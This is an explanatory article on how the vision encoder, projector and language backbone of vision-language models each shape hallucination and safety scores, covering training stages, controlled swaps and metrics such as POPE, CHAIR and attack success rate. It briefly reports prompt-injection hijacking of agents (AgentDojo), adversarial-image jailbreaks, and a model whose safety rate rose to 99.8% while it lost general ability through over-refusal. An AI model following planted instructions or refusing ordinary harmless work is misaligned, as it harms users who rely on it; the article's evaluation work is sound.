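# How the vision encoder, projector and language model each affect hallucination and safety in vision-language models

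## The parts of a vision-language model and how they are trained

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and operate software from screenshots. Most VLMs combine two existing networks, a vision encoder and a pretrained language model, here called the language backbone. The vision encoder turns an image into a sequence of feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe regions of the image. A much smaller module, the projector, converts these into vectors that the language backbone can take as input, and the backbone writes the answer. Some authors call the projector the connector or the adapter.

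VLMs sometimes describe things that are not in the picture, and they sometimes help with requests they should refuse. Developers train models specifically to reduce both failures, but models also differ in their encoder, projector and language backbone. Comparing released models rarely shows which of these parts makes one VLM do worse than another, because of how the parts fit together and the order in which they are trained.

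### One image through the model

The model first cuts the image into square patches. With patches of 14 by 14 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 patches. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used this setting for most of its training. At the same patch size, an image of 448 by 448 pixels becomes 1,024 patches.

The notation here follows *Prismatic VLMs* (Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues, 2024). The vision encoder V turns an image x into V(x), which contains one feature vector for each patch of the image. The encoder combines information across patches, so the vector for a patch of curved white china can also encode that the china is part of a cup. The information in the vectors depends on how the encoder was trained. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with their captions, whereas DINOv2 learned from images without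 any text. CLIP and related encoders were already the default choice when *LLaVA-MORE* (Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues, 2025) compared several encoders and language models under one training protocol.

The projector F then maps each feature vector into the input space of the language backbone, giving F(V(x)). This is necessary because the encoder and the backbone use vectors of different lengths and meanings. In *GroundAnything* (2026), a model for locating objects in images, the encoder's vectors have 1,024 numbers and the backbone's have 2,560. The projector is commonly a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each vector separately. The LLaVA-MORE models use an MLP with two layers. Some designs also merge neighbouring patches at this point. GroundAnything merges each two-by-two block of patches into one vector, reducing 4,096 patches to 1,024 vectors.

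The projected vectors are the visual tokens. They need not resemble the vector of any actual word, but the language backbone processes them as if they were word vectors. The model places them in one sequence with the embedded prompt u, and the language backbone LM generates the answer from that sequence:

answer = LM([F(V(x)); embed(u)])

The language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the visual tokens, the prompt and the answer so far. If the encoder fails to record a detail, neither the projector nor the language model can recover it from the image. The language model will still produce fluent text when the visual tokens are uninformative, because it was first trained to continue text plausibly.

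### Two training stages, and alignment training after them

The usual training recipe comes from LLaVA, a family of open VLMs whose design many research groups have copied. It has two stages with the same objective. The model receives an image and a prompt, and training adjusts the weights to make the reference answer more probable, which formally means reducing −log p(answer | image, prompt). The stages differ in their data and in which weights are updated.

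In the first stage, developers train only the projector, which starts with random weights. They freeze the encoder and the language backbone, meaning that they hold those weights constant. LLaVA-1.5 used about 558,000 captioned images in this stage. Because the backbone cannot adapt, the captions become more probable only if the projector learns to convert image features into inputs that the backbone's existing weights can use.

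The second stage is visual instruction tuning. LLaVA-1.5 used about 665,000 examples for it, a mixture of synthetic conversations about images, questions from older datasets and some text-only dialogue. The developers train the projector and the language backbone together in this stage and keep the encoder frozen. This changes the weights of a backbone that may already have learned to refuse harmful requests, using data that mostly has nothing to do with refusal.

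Not every project uses both stages. Karamcheti and colleagues dropped the first stage after finding it unnecessary. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes models in which only the projector is trained, including one built on the large language model GLM-5.2. Other developers also train the encoder.

Alignment training comes after these stages and is meant to reduce hallucination or harmful answers. (Karamcheti and colleagues use "alignment stage" differently, to mean the projector-only stage, which aligns image features with text.) One common method is preference optimisation, which shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable. Another is safety fine-tuning, which trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals.

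Developers of released models often work on safety at more than one stage of training. Many language backbones have had alignment training on text before a vision encoder is attached. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which documents a family of open models, reports that the developers filtered the pretraining data to reduce the risk of unsafe output. After pretraining, to limit hallucination, they added examples that encourage hedging and refusal. They also took further measures to bring the models into line with Google's safety policies. A safety score for a finished Gemma model therefore reflects these interventions as well as any effect of the architecture.

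### What counts as a hallucination and what counts as unsafe

In a VLM, a hallucination is an answer that asserts something the image does not show, such as a fork in a photograph of a table with only a plate and a knife. Leaving out the knife would instead be an omission, and giving the wrong century for the plate would be an error of knowledge, though studies of text-only models often call any false statement a hallucination. The simplest tests use questions about whether an object is present, such as the yes/no questions in the POPE benchmark.

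Any of the three parts could in principle produce the fork, and the wrong answer would look the same in each case. The encoder might have recorded the knife's handle ambiguously. The projector might have lost a distinction that the encoder had made. Or the language backbone might have received adequate visual tokens but written "fork" because forks often follow plates and knives in text.

The safety outcome is whether the model complies with harmful requests. What counts as harmful depends on the developer's policy. Google DeepMind's list for Gemma 4 covers child sexual abuse material, dangerous content (such as promoting suicide or giving instructions for causing real-world harm), sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set that the model complies with.

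The harmful part of a request to a VLM may be in the image. For example, a user can ask how to make "the item shown" and attach a picture of a weapon. The model has to recognise the weapon to comply, so a poor encoder could make the model look safer than it is. A low attack success rate may reflect a tendency to refuse or a failure to recognise what the image shows, and the difference matters when choosing an encoder.

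### Why the gap between two released models belongs to no single part

Muse Glimmer 30B, which Meta released in August 2026, and Gemma 4 31B are open models of nearly the same size. The comparison table in Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) includes a version of AgentDojo, a test of whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in the material it processes. The attack success rate is 28.4 for Muse Glimmer and 25.6 for Gemma 4. Here, unlike above, "attack success rate" refers to attacks in which the user's own request is harmless.

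Suppose someone wants to put the difference down to vision. Muse Glimmer's encoder has 2 billion parameters, more than three times the 550 million of Gemma's. But the two encoders also have different designs and patch sizes. Muse Glimmer merges patches two by two before projecting them, and its language backbone is a different network from Gemma's. Meta distilled the model from a larger one called Muse, meaning that the small model learned to imitate the large one, while Google DeepMind assembled its own training data. The two companies also did their own safety work. Even on the generous assumption that all these effects simply add up, the comparison supplies one equation:

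2.8 = encoder effect + projector effect + language backbone effect + data effect + alignment effect

The equation has five unknowns, so it cannot be solved for the encoder's share of the 2.8 points. That share could be all of them, none of them, or even negative, if Muse Glimmer's encoder helps but some other difference more than cancels the benefit. If an encoder's effect depends on which language backbone it feeds, there is no fixed "encoder effect" to find, and the equation also has the wrong form.

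Test conditions are another unknown. On MMMU Pro, a set of difficult questions about images, Muse Glimmer scores 74 and Gemma 4 31B scores 73 in Hugging Face's table. Google DeepMind's report gives the same Gemma model 76.9, measured with the largest number of visual tokens it supports. Whatever the reason, Gemma's two scores differ by 3.9 points, nearly four times the gap between the two models in Hugging Face's table, and the higher score would put Gemma ahead.

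Brown and colleagues argue that comparing published models cannot isolate the effect of any one design choice, because the models differ in data, architecture and compute all at once. Cocchi and colleagues make a similar complaint about the specially curated datasets that come with newer models. Both groups therefore trained new models and kept most things fixed. This is expensive, which is probably the main reason controlled evidence tends to come from small models.

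### Which models of 2026 still come apart

Not every vision-language model follows the three-part design. In DeepMind's Flamingo (2022), image features enter through new cross-attention layers inserted at many depths of the language model, rather than through the input sequence. The connection between vision and language is therefore spread throughout the network, so replacing it means changing many layers instead of one small module at the input.

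Joint training also blurs the division between the parts. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the conventional approach adds images late in a language model's training and in high proportions. Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer, instead trained K2.5 on text and images together. Qwen describes its Qwen3.5-9B as a language model "with Vision Encoder" and attributes its performance to early fusion, which means training on text and image tokens together from an early stage. *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its model card still lists a separate encoder, *MoonViT-V2*, with 401 million. But this encoder started from random weights and was trained jointly with the language model, so unlike CLIP, it was never a standalone model.

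Other models have no encoder. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) identifies Gemma 4 12B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large open-weight models to handle text, audio and images without one.

| Model | Separate vision encoder | How vision and language came together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | 150M parameters | encoder frozen during pretraining |
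| Gemma 4 26B-A4B and 31B | 550M parameters | encoder frozen during pretraining |
| Gemma 4 12B | none; a 35M-parameter projection | one network trained from scratch |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 2B parameters | encoder frozen, according to Brown and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-9B | yes | early fusion |
| Kimi K3 | 401M parameters | encoder trained from random weights with the language model |
| Inkling | none | image patches projected straight into the language model |

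So most of these families still have an encoder that can be detached and used elsewhere. GroundAnything connects Kimi K3's encoder architecture to the architecture of Qwen3-4B, a small language model from a different company. *VisionPangu* (2026) takes the encoder out of a finished VLM, InternVL3-2B, tunes it further and attaches it to another language model through an MLP. A language backbone trained alongside one encoder still has weights suited to that encoder's output after the encoder is swapped, so some of the change in score may come from the mismatch between the backbone and the new encoder.

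A model without an encoder has none to swap, so researchers can learn what an encoder contributes by training matched models with and without one. Brown and colleagues did this with language backbones of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, training everything from scratch and matching total compute. They point out that an ordinary encoder combines prior visual training, parameters reserved for images, and a position ahead of the language model. The prior training made little difference, since an encoder that started from random weights did about as well as a pretrained one. The reserved parameters did matter, since encoder-free models were worse at answering questions about images, even after the researchers enlarged the backbone by as many parameters as the encoder has. The position mattered little, since image-only modules inside the backbone's early layers did about as well as an encoder in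 front of it.

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder* (2026) also finds that encoder-free models perform worse at the scales it measured, but its fitted curves predict that they will catch up within practical training budgets. Brown and colleagues tested visual question answering and language ability but not hallucination or harmful compliance, where the ranking may differ.

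## Stating what is compared and what is held fixed

The claim that the encoder matters for hallucination can mean that a new VLM built with a different encoder would hallucinate less, that replacing the encoder in an existing VLM would improve it, or that a VLM's current encoder needs more training. Each reading requires its own experiment, and these experiments can produce conflicting results even with the same components and test.

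### Three effects of one part

Let (V, F, LM) be a finished model, in which developers trained the projector F and the language backbone LM to work with the encoder V. S is the model's score on some test. Let V₂ be another encoder, and let F₂ and LM₂ be the projector and backbone that the same training recipe produces with V₂ in place of V. Primes mark the weights that result when the recipe also updates the encoder. The three readings then correspond to three differences:

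retrained-swap effect = S(V₂, F₂, LM₂) − S(V, F, LM)

plug-in effect = S(V₂, F, LM) − S(V, F, LM)

unfreezing effect = S(V′, F′, LM′) − S(V, F, LM)

A developer choosing parts for a new model needs to know the retrained-swap effect. The plug-in effect matters more to someone who wants to repair a deployed model without retraining it. The same definitions apply to the language backbone, but a plug-in swap is rarely possible there because the projector produces vectors for one particular backbone. The replacement has to accept the same inputs, as another fine-tuned version of the same model might.

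The plug-in effect includes the mismatch between a new encoder and parts trained for the old one, which can harm performance even when the new encoder is just as good. Suppose V₂ outputs the same numbers as V but in reverse order within each feature vector, so it records the same information about the image. The existing projector would multiply each number by a weight meant for a different one, and the backbone would receive nonsense. Retraining can fix this completely, because a projector with its first-layer weights also reversed computes exactly what the old one did. In this case, the retrained-swap effect is about zero and the plug-in effect is large and negative. If V₂ also recorded more detail than V, the two effects could have opposite signs.

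*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of swap in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The replacement encoders were adversarially trained, meaning trained on images with small pixel changes chosen to mislead a model. On POPE, the model with the original CLIP encoder had an F1 score of 86.27 (F1 balances false alarms against missed objects, and higher is better). With two CLIP variants, FARE and Sim-CLIP, plugged in without retraining, it scored 77.65 and 74.33. With two other encoders, for which the researchers retrained the projector and backbone, it scored 82.02 and 82.89. The smaller losses are consistent with retraining repairing the mismatch. But the second pair of encoders also had two to three times as many parameters as CLIP and were adversarially trained on a much larger scale, so retraining may not explain the whole difference. Testing the same encoder with and without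 retraining would isolate the effect of retraining.

Whether changing the encoder helps or hurts can also depend on the metric. *Robust CLIP* (2024), which introduced FARE, found that replacing CLIP with FARE lowered POPE scores but reduced harmful outputs when attackers altered the image. In the *Robust-LLaVA* tests, such an attack produced 503 toxic outputs with CLIP and 299 with FARE.

The unfreezing effect is the change caused by training the encoder, so it can be negative even when the encoder is a good choice. In the 2024 experiments by Karamcheti and colleagues, models with CLIP scored 75.32 on VQAv2, a general set of questions about photographs, against 68.26 for models with an encoder trained to classify images. In a separate comparison at higher resolution, updating CLIP's weights instead of freezing them lowered the VQAv2 score from 77.09 to 73.53. Both results show that the encoder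 matters, but the first supports choosing CLIP and the second supports leaving it frozen.

Whether training the other parts helps or hurts can also depend on the encoder. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) trained the projector and backbone on adversarial images. With ordinary CLIP features, this made the model worse on both altered and unaltered images. With an encoder that was already robust, it improved results under attack by 1.9 points on a captioning score and 4.3% in accuracy on visual questions. They also explain that plug-in encoders tend to bring only modest gains in robustness because the encoders' developers keep the features close to CLIP's, so that existing models can still use them. This constraint is unnecessary when the model is retrained with the new encoder.

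Some experiments fall between a plug-in swap and a fully retrained one. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which introduces a new way to train encoders, tests them by training only the projector and keeping the encoder and language model frozen. SigLIP was the weakest of three encoders in that test, although it was the strongest at zero-shot image classification. A frozen backbone may work best with different features from a trainable one, so a report of an "encoder effect" should list which parts the researchers retrained.

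### An encoder is a bundle of choices

In *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026), the researchers describe their swap precisely. They kept the rest of the pipeline identical, including the Vicuna-7B language backbone, and replaced only the encoder's checkpoint, meaning its saved weights. But a checkpoint carries many earlier decisions with it. The encoders that Cocchi and colleagues compared all share one architecture, ViT-L/14, and still differ in most other ways:

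| Encoder | Pretraining | Image width in pixels | Visual tokens | POPE, 3.8B backbone | POPE, 9B backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million image-text pairs | 336 | 576 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images, no text | 224 | 256 | 85.5 | 85.3 |
| SigLIP | billions of image-text pairs, different objective from CLIP | 384 | 729 | 86.4 | 86.1 |

Cocchi and colleagues attribute SigLIP's generally strong results to its higher resolution and, mostly, to the scale of its pretraining. They may be right, but SigLIP differs from CLIP in both respects, so the comparison can't separate their effects. On POPE, replacing CLIP with SigLIP raises the score by 0.5 points with the smaller backbone and lowers it by 0.7 with the larger one, so it isn't clear that there is a single encoder effect to explain.

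Two more choices are easy to miss because they are in the code around the encoder. One is how to make a rectangular image square. Karamcheti and colleagues found that stretching images instead of padding them raised CLIP's score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, from 44.45 to 49.66. With SigLIP, the two methods did about equally well overall. An experiment that pads every image treats both encoders identically but probably handicaps CLIP. The other choice is which layer to read features from. LLaVA, which was built around CLIP, uses the next-to-last layer, and Karamcheti and colleagues did the same for all their encoders. Another encoder may have its most useful features in a different layer.

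Isolating the effect of one difference between encoders usually requires training new ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, in *Data or Language Supervision*. The published CLIP was trained with captions, unlike DINO, but it was also trained on far more images. So they trained both methods on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture and number of passes through the data, and put the resulting encoders into LLaVA-1.5. The two models scored within half a point of each other on general questions, on reasoning, and on documents and charts. The only clear gap was in reading text in images, where the model with CLIP scored 47.5% and the one with DINO scored 40.0%.

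For comparison, the published CLIP beat the published DINOv2 by 9 points on VQAv2 in Karamcheti and colleagues' tests. This suggests that a good part of CLIP's usual advantage comes from its data. I would not estimate how much, because the benchmarks differ and Liu and colleagues' encoders were much weaker than the published ones, which could hide a real difference. Liu and colleagues also did not report a separate hallucination score.

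"The same training" also needs a definition that specifies which stages count and whether compute or data is matched. SigLIP 2 was pretrained on 40 billion image-text samples, and an experiment that equalises only the later stages ignores that pretraining. Brown and colleagues matched total compute, counting every training stage except instruction tuning. Their designs use different amounts of compute per token, so the models processed different amounts of data. Whether to match compute or data depends on the question. A developer who downloads a finished encoder doesn't have to pretrain it, and Brown and colleagues also ran a comparison that left out the encoder's pretraining compute.

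A comparison can also be unfair when the models share the same settings. Shukor and colleagues found that models without encoders did as well as models with them, or slightly better, but Brown and colleagues suspect that this earlier study used too low a learning rate for the encoder. Brown and colleagues checked their own result at learning rates from half to twice the original value, and models with encoders still did better.

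### A language backbone brings its earlier alignment

Replacing the language model can change its size, pretraining data, tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking and may include standing instructions. Karamcheti and colleagues compared Llama-2, a base model trained only to continue text, with Vicuna, a version tuned for conversation, and gave each its own template. Vicuna's template includes a request for "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", while Llama-2's has no such instruction. They observed that the Vicuna models wrote longer answers and hallucinated more. Vicuna's weights could explain this difference, and so could the request for detail in its template.

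Earlier safety tuning is the most serious problem when separating what each component contributes from the effects of alignment training. *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) uses two LLaVA models with the same CLIP encoder, one built on Vicuna-7B and the other on Llama-2-13B-Chat, partly to test whether a defence also works in a larger model. But Llama-2-13B-Chat had also been through repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback on attempts to provoke harmful answers. If it refuses more often, the cause may be that training rather than its size.

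Text-only tuning of a language model before vision-language training can affect hallucination. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) aims to make language models rely more on the material they receive by placing relevant background before each answer during this tuning and training the model only on the answer. The paper applied either this method or standard instruction tuning to the same three base models, then gave every model identical vision-language training. The method raised POPE F1 by 0.8 points with Llama 2 7B, 0.4 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.9 with Qwen 2.5 7B. The POPE scores of Cocchi and colleagues' three larger language backbones span only 1.7 points. The effect was bigger when models described images freely. With Llama 2, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image fell from 9.3% to 7.3%.

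Now suppose a researcher swaps chat model A for chat model B. The difference in score has two sources:

chat gap = base gap + (tuning effect in B − tuning effect in A)

The base gap is the difference between VLMs built on the untuned versions of A and B, and a tuning effect is the change from a base version to its chat version. In an invented example, VLMs built on the chat versions of A and B have attack success rates of 20% and 35%, a gap of 15 points. If the base versions score 60% and 62%, only 2 of those points come from the base models. The other 13 come from tuning, which lowered the rate by 40 points in A but only 27 in B. Testing only the chat versions would not reveal this split. A base and a chat version from one family give the tuning effect for that family, and comparing two families takes a pair from each.

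Even these pairs need careful interpretation, because chat models differ widely in how much safety work went into them, as Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat show. A VLM with a base backbone may also learn to refuse during visual instruction tuning, since the LLaVA-1.5 data include about 40,000 text-only conversations with ChatGPT, many of which contain unsafe requests and guarded replies. Karamcheti and colleagues found that these examples gave VLMs with base backbones at least minimal safeguards.

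### A specification for one comparison

A retrained swap could test the claim that encoders trained with captions make VLMs hallucinate less than encoders trained on images alone.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Factor | pretrained vision encoder |
| Levels | CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2 ViT-L/14, both with 224-pixel images and 256 visual tokens |
| Fixed: language backbone | base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with one plain question-and-answer template |
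| Fixed: training | LLaVA-1.5's two stages and data, without the text-only conversations; encoder frozen; no alignment training afterwards |
| Fixed: other settings | two-layer MLP projector, next-to-last encoder layer, method of resizing images, batch order, test prompts |
| Cannot be fixed | pretraining objective, pretraining images, and how well the shared settings suit each encoder |
| Quantity estimated | average difference in POPE F1 between matched training runs |

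In symbols, the quantity is

Δ = (1/n) Σᵣ [S(CLIP, r) − S(DINOv2, r)]

where r is the random seed, which sets the projector's starting weights and the order of the training examples, and n is the number of seeds. The two encoders' feature vectors have the same length, so both models in a pair can start from an identical projector. With only one seed, a small Δ could easily be an accident of that run.

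Repeating the experiment with the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B would show whether Δ depends on the backbone's earlier alignment. CLIP and DINOv2 differ in their pretraining images as well as in their use of captions, so Δ measures the overall effect of choosing CLIP over DINOv2. Testing the effect of captions alone would require encoders trained on the same images, like those of Liu and colleagues.

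## Choosing scores that can show a component's effect

The comparison of CLIP and DINOv2 above measures hallucination with POPE F1. F1 rises when a model recognises more of what is in the picture, but it can also rise when the model becomes more inclined to answer "yes". Retraining with a new encoder could cause either change. Other common scores for hallucination and safety have similar weaknesses, and some barely depend on the image.

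### POPE and the habit of answering "yes"

POPE consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built it from 500 photographs in COCO, a collection in which annotators have marked 80 types of object. For each photograph, three questions are about objects that are present and three are about objects that are absent. In one version of the test, the absent objects are chosen at random, and in another they are common objects. In the hardest, "adversarial" version, they are objects that often appear alongside those in the photograph, such as a mouse when there is a laptop. With all three versions and two further image collections, the benchmark has 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

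Let TP be the number of present objects that the model confirms and FN the number that it denies. FP is the number of absent objects that it claims to see, TN is the number that it correctly denies, and N is the number of questions. Then:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / N

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

share of "yes" = (TP + FP) / N

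F1 leaves out true negatives (TN), so correctly denying an absent object does not directly raise the score. On a test where half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 66.7. MultiModal-GPT, an early VLM, answered "yes" to every question in two of Li and colleagues' three tests.

The same bias can be harder to spot in a better model. Suppose a model sees well enough to answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on the other 400, and that half the questions in each group concern present objects. Changing only how often it guesses "yes" gives these results:

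| Guesses that are "yes" | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | F1 | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 300 | 0 | 200 | 500 | 80% | 75.0 | 30% |
| half | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 80% | 80.0 | 50% |
| all | 500 | 200 | 0 | 300 | 80% | 83.3 | 70% |

F1 varies by more than 8 points although the model's visual ability is the same in every row. In this example, raising the share of "yes" answers from 50% to 55% adds about one point to F1, which is more than either change in POPE score that Cocchi and colleagues found when they replaced CLIP with SigLIP. An encoder comparison should therefore report accuracy and the share of "yes" answers as well as F1.

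A strong lean towards "yes" or "no" usually lowers accuracy somewhat too, because real models have degrees of confidence. With open models, researchers can avoid this by recording log p(yes) − log p(no) for every question and computing how often a question about a present object gets a higher value than a question about an absent one. A uniform lean towards "yes" adds the same amount to every value, so it doesn't change this result.

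Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than caption-based scores. Across four wordings of the question, LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.78. But LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in their main tests, and a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7 with any wording. Their comparison of models' answers with their captions is more convincing. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 and mentioned five.

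### CHAIR, AMBER and caption length

CHAIR measures hallucination in descriptions, where the model chooses which objects to mention. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined one version per object and one per sentence, which researchers now usually apply to whole captions:

CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

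A program maps the caption's words to COCO's 80 object types, so "player" counts as a person. An object counts as hallucinated if it appears neither in COCO's object labels nor in the captions people wrote for the same image. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources because people leave objects out of their captions and say "table" for furniture that the labels do not cover.

In one of their examples, a model describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there is no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is hallucinated, so CHAIR_I is 1/3. For CHAIR_S, the caption counts as hallucinated. An imaginary hat would not have counted, because hats are not among the 80 object types that CHAIR checks.

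Longer captions give a model more chances to be wrong. Suppose each object it mentions has a 5% chance of being hallucinated, independently of the others. CHAIR_I is then 5% on average at any length, but CHAIR_S rises from 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% for captions with three objects to 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34% for captions with eight. A new language backbone that only lengthened captions from three objects to eight would therefore more than double CHAIR_S, even though each object was no more likely to be hallucinated.

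In practice CHAIR_I changes with caption length too, perhaps because models mention the most obvious objects first. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its average caption length rose from 64 to 91, its CHAIR_I from 10.5% to 18.8%, and its CHAIR_S from 32.7% to 62.7%. LLaVA had a lower CHAIR_I than MultiModal-GPT when asked for "a short caption", but a higher one when asked for "a brief description". Karamcheti and colleagues observed that Vicuna models wrote longer answers and hallucinated more, and the length of the answers could partly explain the hallucination.

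*Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) follows what it describes as standard practice, asking for a detailed description and allowing at most 512 tokens. Captions can still differ in length under this limit. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions, because a model can lower its CHAIR scores by writing shorter captions. Researchers could also compute CHAIR from only the first few objects that each model mentions.

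AMBER builds this check into the benchmark. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, combined a description task with yes/no questions about whether objects exist, what attributes they have and how they relate to each other. The scoring does not need another language model. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) gives the benchmark's size as 1,004 samples and lists four scores for descriptions. Let M be the set of objects in an answer, A the annotated objects in the image, and H a list of absent objects that people might plausibly imagine there:

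CHAIR = 1 − |M ∩ A| / |M|

Cover = |M ∩ A| / |A|

Cog = |M ∩ H| / |M|

Hal = share of answers with CHAIR above zero

If swapping a component lowers both CHAIR and Cover, the model may just be mentioning fewer objects. A lower CHAIR with an equal or higher Cover is better evidence that the model describes images more accurately.

### Attack success needs over-refusal beside it

For n harmful requests, the attack success rate is

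ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ Iᵢ

where Iᵢ is 1 if a judge labels answer i unsafe and 0 otherwise. The judge is usually another model. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMT*, a benchmark of harmful conversations about images, used GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human labels 89% of the time. Their criteria varied by topic. An answer about finance, for example, had to state that it was not professional advice. On such items, a new backbone could raise the attack success rate just by leaving out disclaimers.

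The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. On harmful requests, the refusal rate and the attack success rate can add up to less than 100%, because some answers are neither refusals nor harmful. For example, a model that mistakes a weapon for a kitchen tool may give useless but harmless instructions. Reporting both rates shows how common such answers are.

Over-refusal is the refusal rate on harmless requests. Unless it is measured, a model that is no longer useful can look like the safest one. *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B after text-only "unlearning", which is training meant to remove harmful behaviour. Its safety rate on SafeBench was 99.8%, the highest of eight versions of the model, but it scored zero on MME and MMVet, two tests of general ability, where it tended to produce repetitive text.

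### Hallucination scores with altered images and loaded questions

A hallucination score is only useful for comparing encoders if it changes with what the encoder provides. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested this on seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They deleted visual tokens at random, blacked out part of the image, or removed the image. For POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes", they also either blacked out a box around the object or used an image generator to replace the object with something else. The table gives results for five of the models, in percent.

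| Model | Accuracy: normal image | Accuracy: 75% black | Accuracy: no image | "Yes": object visible | "Yes": object boxed out | "Yes": object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94 | 76 | 50 | 97 | 71 | 63 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95 | 77 | 50 | 93 | 44 | 27 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97 | 78 | 50 | 99 | 84 | 34 |
| InternVL3-8B | 98 | 80 | 50 | 97 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94 | 80 | 57 | 96 | 59 | 50 |

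The models do use the image, since their accuracy falls to about the level of guessing without it. But deleting 75% of the visual tokens lowered accuracy by only about 3% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and the smallest Qwen model. This result alone is weak evidence that detail is unnecessary, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches, and the remaining tokens may still describe the deleted regions. The test with replaced objects gives stronger evidence. LLaVA still answered "yes" in 63% of cases when asked about the original object, although a few of those answers may be right if the photograph contained a second object of the same type.

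When POPE asks whether an object is in an image, a model often seems able to answer "yes" from the surrounding scene alone. Two encoders that differ in how well they record small objects could therefore get nearly equal scores, so a small difference on POPE is weak evidence that the choice of encoder does not matter. Images with replaced objects should separate such encoders better, because the correct answer changes while most of the scene stays the same.

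HalluScope separates the influence of the scene from the influence of the question. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built it from two sets of 3,000 COCO images with four questions per image. For a picture of a baseball game, the first three ask whether there is a bat (present), a statue (absent and unrelated) and a baseball cap (absent but plausible). The fourth asks what logo is on the batter's cap, and the model passes only if it rejects the assumption that there is a cap. These are the percentages of correct responses on the set that uses COCO's own object labels:

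| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | False assumption rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that hallucinations now come mostly from the prompt and from learned associations between objects, rather than from poor vision. The last column supports the claim about prompts, since every model did much worse when the question was worded as if the object was there. The third column is harder to interpret, because telling a baseball cap from a helmet takes better vision than ruling out a statue, and a model may rely more on associations when the visual evidence is unclear. Plausible objects are also the ones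 an automatic labelling process is most likely to mark as absent by mistake. Training the same backbone with several encoders would show how much of the drop better vision can remove.

### Safety scores that depend on the text or the attachment

In many safety benchmarks, the text of the request already reveals the harm. Hu and colleagues call this visual safety information leakage. An unsafe item leaks if a judge J reaches the same verdict without the image:

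J(text, image) = J(text) = unsafe

On SafeBench, the safety classifier LlamaGuard3-11B-Vision labelled 54.8% of items unsafe when given the image, and 54.4% of all items unsafe both with the image and from the text alone. The gap between these two figures was below one percentage point on all four benchmarks tested. This could mean that the text alone usually reveals the harm, or that the classifier pays little attention to images. A training experiment supports the first explanation. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on text alone raised its safety rate on the VLSafe benchmark from 25.3% to 99.6%, close to the 99.9% reached by the best method that trained on images and text.

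Hu and colleagues then built VLSBench, which has 2,241 items with harmless-looking text. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests to remove clues to the harm, then filtered out rewrites that were still harmful or had lost their meaning. One item pairs a picture of drugs and syringes with a question about getting fast results with "this equipment". On this benchmark, text-only training did worse than training on images and text.

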